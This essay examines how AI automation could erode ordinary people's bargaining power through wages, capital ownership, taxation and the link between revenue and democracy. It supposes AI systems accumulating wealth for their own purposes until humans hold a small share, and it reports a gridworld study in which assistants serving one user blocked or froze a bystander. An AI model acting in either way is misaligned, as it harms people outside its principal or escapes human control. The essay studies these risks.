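Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds an economic model that distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality and the arts, can stay at the same level while everything else expands. Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. If half of us stopped working today, Restrepo writes, the economy would collapse, but in the world of the model "we would not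 be missed." A strike by waiters, for example, would inconvenience customers without stopping the economy.

Until then, the people in the remaining bottlenecks could become more powerful. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days. The staff could win because nobody else could do their jobs, and Microsoft had offered to hire them.

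AI companies have automated much of their programming, but models still failed to design useful tests of AI systems for METR. Researchers who can choose good experiments therefore still have some bargaining power, because they can withhold their work, while programmers who only carry out other people's designs have less.

The change in the wider economy is less clear. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether job losses from AI are visible in national figures yet. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, calls a dramatic and lasting fall in labour's share of income highly unlikely, because displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labour market for good. That expectation is reasonable while AI can do only some jobs, but much weaker if AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to.

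### What automation does to wages

Partial automation can raise wages even as workers' share of income falls, because better machines can increase each worker's output by more than enough to offset the smaller share. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to labour's falling share.

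Full automation removes the reason for this. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. AI takes over the easy tasks first. Each advance displaces workers, but it also makes the economy more productive and encourages investment, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people. The result depends on which tasks are left:

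- If there are always enough tasks too hard for machines, wages can rise forever.
- If human tasks have a maximum difficulty and machines reach it, wages collapse, however much people save and invest.
- Wages can also collapse earlier, if automation spreads faster than investment can make the remaining workers scarce again.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation within 5 or 20 years makes output grow about ten times as fast as usual while wages collapse. A society could prevent the collapse by reserving enough "nostalgic jobs", as they call roles such as judge and priest, for people. This would also preserve some power to strike, since a country cannot hold trials without judges.

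Restrepo is more optimistic about pay. In his model, nobody earns more than the cost of having a computer do the same work. If software can do a translator's job for $4 an hour, no employer will pay her $5, however rich the economy becomes. Yet total wages never fall below their pre-AI level, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Labour's share of income still shrinks towards zero as computing power grows.

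The argument is weakest where it relies on the zone, because the zone's farmers would have to outbid AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand their supply. The economy he starts from also has no computers or other machines, whereas today's workers earn more partly because they use equipment that AI firms might put to better use. Matthew Barnett, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages could fall below what a person needs to live.

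### Who owns the machines

If wages become tiny compared with income from capital, most people's position depends on what they own. In the past, accumulating capital tended to help workers too, because extra tools were of little use without workers to use them. The economist Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this protection disappears once robots can use the tools. Wealthy people can then keep accumulating capital without lowering its returns or raising anyone's wages.

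About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net worth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which are of little use to a robot economy. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa. Trammell thinks full automation could push the coefficient to around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns.

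AI systems could also come to control wealth themselves. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and AI systems control the other 1%. Suppose also that, after spending, people's wealth grows by 5% a year and the AI systems' wealth by 20%.

| Year | People's wealth, as a multiple of the start | AI-controlled wealth, as a multiple of the start | People's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
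| 20 | 2.7 | 38 | 87% |
| 40 | 7.0 | 1,470 | 32% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 9,100 | 11% |
| 60 | 18.7 | 56,300 | 3% |

AI systems overtake people in the 35th year. After 50 years, people are more than eleven times as rich as at the start and own a ninth of everything.

### Would people decline like the aristocracy?

Barnett thinks a decline of this kind need not be bad. Europe's aristocrats lost their dominance in the Industrial Revolution, but many of them went on living well, and some grew rich from industry. Because the economy can grow, one group can gain without another losing. Barnett expects wages to collapse but, like Hanson, he expects people to live on their legally protected property, as retired people do.

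The table supports his central point, because people's share falls by almost nine-tenths while their wealth grows every year. But whether they can buy more depends on what they want to buy. Robots could make clothes and medicines very cheap, but they can't increase the supply of land in London. Total wealth in the example grows about 102-fold in 50 years. If land prices rose at the same rate, a person whose wealth had grown 11.5-fold could afford only about a ninth as much land as before. A family that already owned its house would avoid this problem, unless it owed tax based on the house's value.

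The table also gives only the total for all people, and those who start with no wealth gain nothing from 5% growth. Barnett's comparison with retired people applies to the quarter of Americans without wealth only if someone provides them with a pension.

The reason for the gap in growth also matters. If people earn 20% on their investments and spend three-quarters of it, they could stop the decline by spending less. But they might earn only 5% because they can't get into the best investments. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that something like this happened to the aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Their wealth was in farmland, while the growth was in factories and railways, which often belonged to newcomers. Today's investors could have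 the same problem if most of the growth comes from young private companies that index funds don't hold. By Trammell's figures, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

Readers disagreed about what became of the aristocrats. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that people notice the royal families that survived and overlook those that didn't, such as the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Both outcomes happened, so we can't tell from the comparison which to expect. Aristocrats could also take jobs in the new economy or marry into it. The industrialists who displaced them needed food and clean air too, but AI systems wouldn't.

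Peaceful decline is therefore possible, but only if property rights last after people can no longer defend them. Even then, people would have little say over where civilisation went. Barnett adds that AI systems may deserve a share of the future for their own sake. If so, the outcome might be good overall, but no better for the people who lost out.

### Taxing AI wealth

Governments could slow the decline in people's bargaining power by taxing AI-controlled wealth and giving people the money. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect governments to rely more on taxing what people buy as job losses reduce the revenue from wage taxes. Taxes on purchases would also stop working if AI systems used a growing share of resources for their own purposes, such as building more data centres, and governments would then need to change taxes again.

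In the model's extreme case, an AI entity owns all the capital and people live on what the government takes from it. Taxing more now leaves less to tax later, much as cutting more from a growing tree leaves less to cut later. In the simplest version, the best annual tax rate on the AI entity's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. If the capital yields 20% a year and people are less willing to wait for the benefits, the best rate is about 11%. In the example above, an 11% tax on AI-controlled wealth would cut its growth from 20% to about 7% a year, only slightly faster than the growth of people's wealth.

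The model assumes the government can collect the tax. Trammell thinks this would get harder, because owners can move their investments abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its taxes, and the investor puts all new money into the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital after about ten years. At a 100% return, which a robot economy might allow, this would take one year. Governments would have to agree on a common tax, and any country that refused could outgrow the rest.

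### What oil income did to democracy

A government that succeeded in taxing AI would no longer depend on its citizens for money. Political scientists have studied a similar situation in countries that depend on oil revenue. Hossein Mahdavy observed in 1970 that a government with oil income could fund itself without taxing its people, which left it freer to buy off some opponents and repress others. Later writers summed up the idea as "no representation without taxation", meaning that a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes is under less pressure to represent them.

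The evidence is divided. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008), Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy. In the published version (2011), they argue that earlier studies had mistaken other lasting differences between countries for effects of oil.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data, which go back to 1800, and found that the effect appeared late. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil became democratic more than twice as often, or five times as often when the researchers counted only the larger producers as oil states. Andersen and Ross think this changed because governments nationalised the industry and kept the profits, most of which had gone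 to a few foreign companies until the 1970s.

But Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find that any such effect is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Major producers such as Mexico and Indonesia became democracies at the end of the last century, and Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped some new democracies last. A government's institutions and allies seem to matter a great deal. Norway, for example, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

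The timing in Andersen and Ross's data may be the most useful finding for AI. If AI companies kept most of their profits, governments would still need money from citizens, as many did when foreign companies kept the profits from oil. Heavy taxes on AI profits would reduce that need. A fund that paid each citizen directly would preserve some of that need, provided officials couldn't stop the payments.

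The comparison with oil understates the risk in one respect. Oil revenue replaced taxes, but oil states still needed soldiers, police and clerks, and Iranian oil workers helped bring down the Shah by striking in 1978. AI could replace all of these workers. The comparison may overstate the risk in another respect, because most of the evidence concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies, while many of the countries with the most AI already have courts and elections that people can use while officials still need their work.

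### Why elites gave people the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain much of the spread of voting in nineteenth-century Europe as the solution to a commitment problem. When crowds threatened revolution, the elite could promise them higher wages or cheaper bread, but it could break the promise once the crowds had gone home. Giving people the vote made the promise more credible because it let them defend their gains later. On this account, people won the vote because they could organise and frighten those in power.

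Other explanations for why elites extended the vote don't depend on a threat of revolution. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that part of Britain's elite wanted a larger electorate so that politicians would spend money on sanitation and other public goods instead of favours. Parties have also extended the vote hoping to win the new voters, as Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives did in 1867. Governments that relied on mass armies had another reason to extend it. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, and to many women, in 1918.

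Automation would affect these motives differently. An AI-equipped police force would make revolution less frightening to elites, and an army of drones would need few conscripts. A divided elite could still want voters as allies, which is one way rivalry between AI companies might help people. Elites would also still want clean water, but they might find it cheaper to supply only their own neighbourhoods.

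These theories explain why elites granted the vote. Taking it away is a different problem, because a government that tries has to defeat people who already have parties, courts and newspapers on their side. People who lost economic power would therefore not immediately lose the vote, but officials would have fewer reasons to obey election results.

Trammell thinks democracy could survive full automation, because people can get power from their ability to cause destruction as well as from being needed for production. AI might spread that ability widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. He hopes people can find a form of it strong enough to give them a say but too weak to devastate the world. It is hard to see what would meet both conditions. Threatening to release a virus would endanger the people making the threat, and it would give governments a strong reason to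 watch everyone.

### People whom nobody's assistant serves

Loyal AI delegates might not protect people with little bargaining power, because an assistant that is loyal to one person can make life worse for another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this with Disempower-Grid, a set of simple simulated worlds. Each world is a five-by-five grid containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, and whenever one gets there, a new goal appears elsewhere. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user.

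The measure of the bystander's power was how much its own moves affected the state of the world three steps later. Its moves matter when it can walk in several directions, but not when boxes surround it, because every move then leaves it in the same place. The bystander counted as disempowered when its moves mattered less than they did with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, out of 100 for each row.

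| What the assistant could do | Trained to keep the user's options open | Trained to infer the user's goal and help reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no reward for harming anyone. In one layout, it moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user would never need that square. The 96% figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. The researchers suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The assistants trained to keep the user's options open already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason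 to freeze it.

A more capable assistant was therefore not always worse for the bystander, and its training objective mattered more as its abilities grew. The percentages measure how often the bystander lost influence, not how much it lost. The simulated bystander also couldn't complain, go elsewhere or get an assistant of its own, as real people would.

Giving everyone an AI assistant would help people keep some bargaining power. If a manager's assistant books every good meeting room, her colleagues' assistants can book earlier or offer to swap. But an assistant can bargain only with what its owner has, so one acting for someone with no job, savings or vote could be perfectly loyal and still have nothing to offer.

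Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to value the user's and the bystander's options equally. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Customers choosing between rival assistants would have reason to prefer one that served only them, so companies might not sell the fairer kind unless the law required it.
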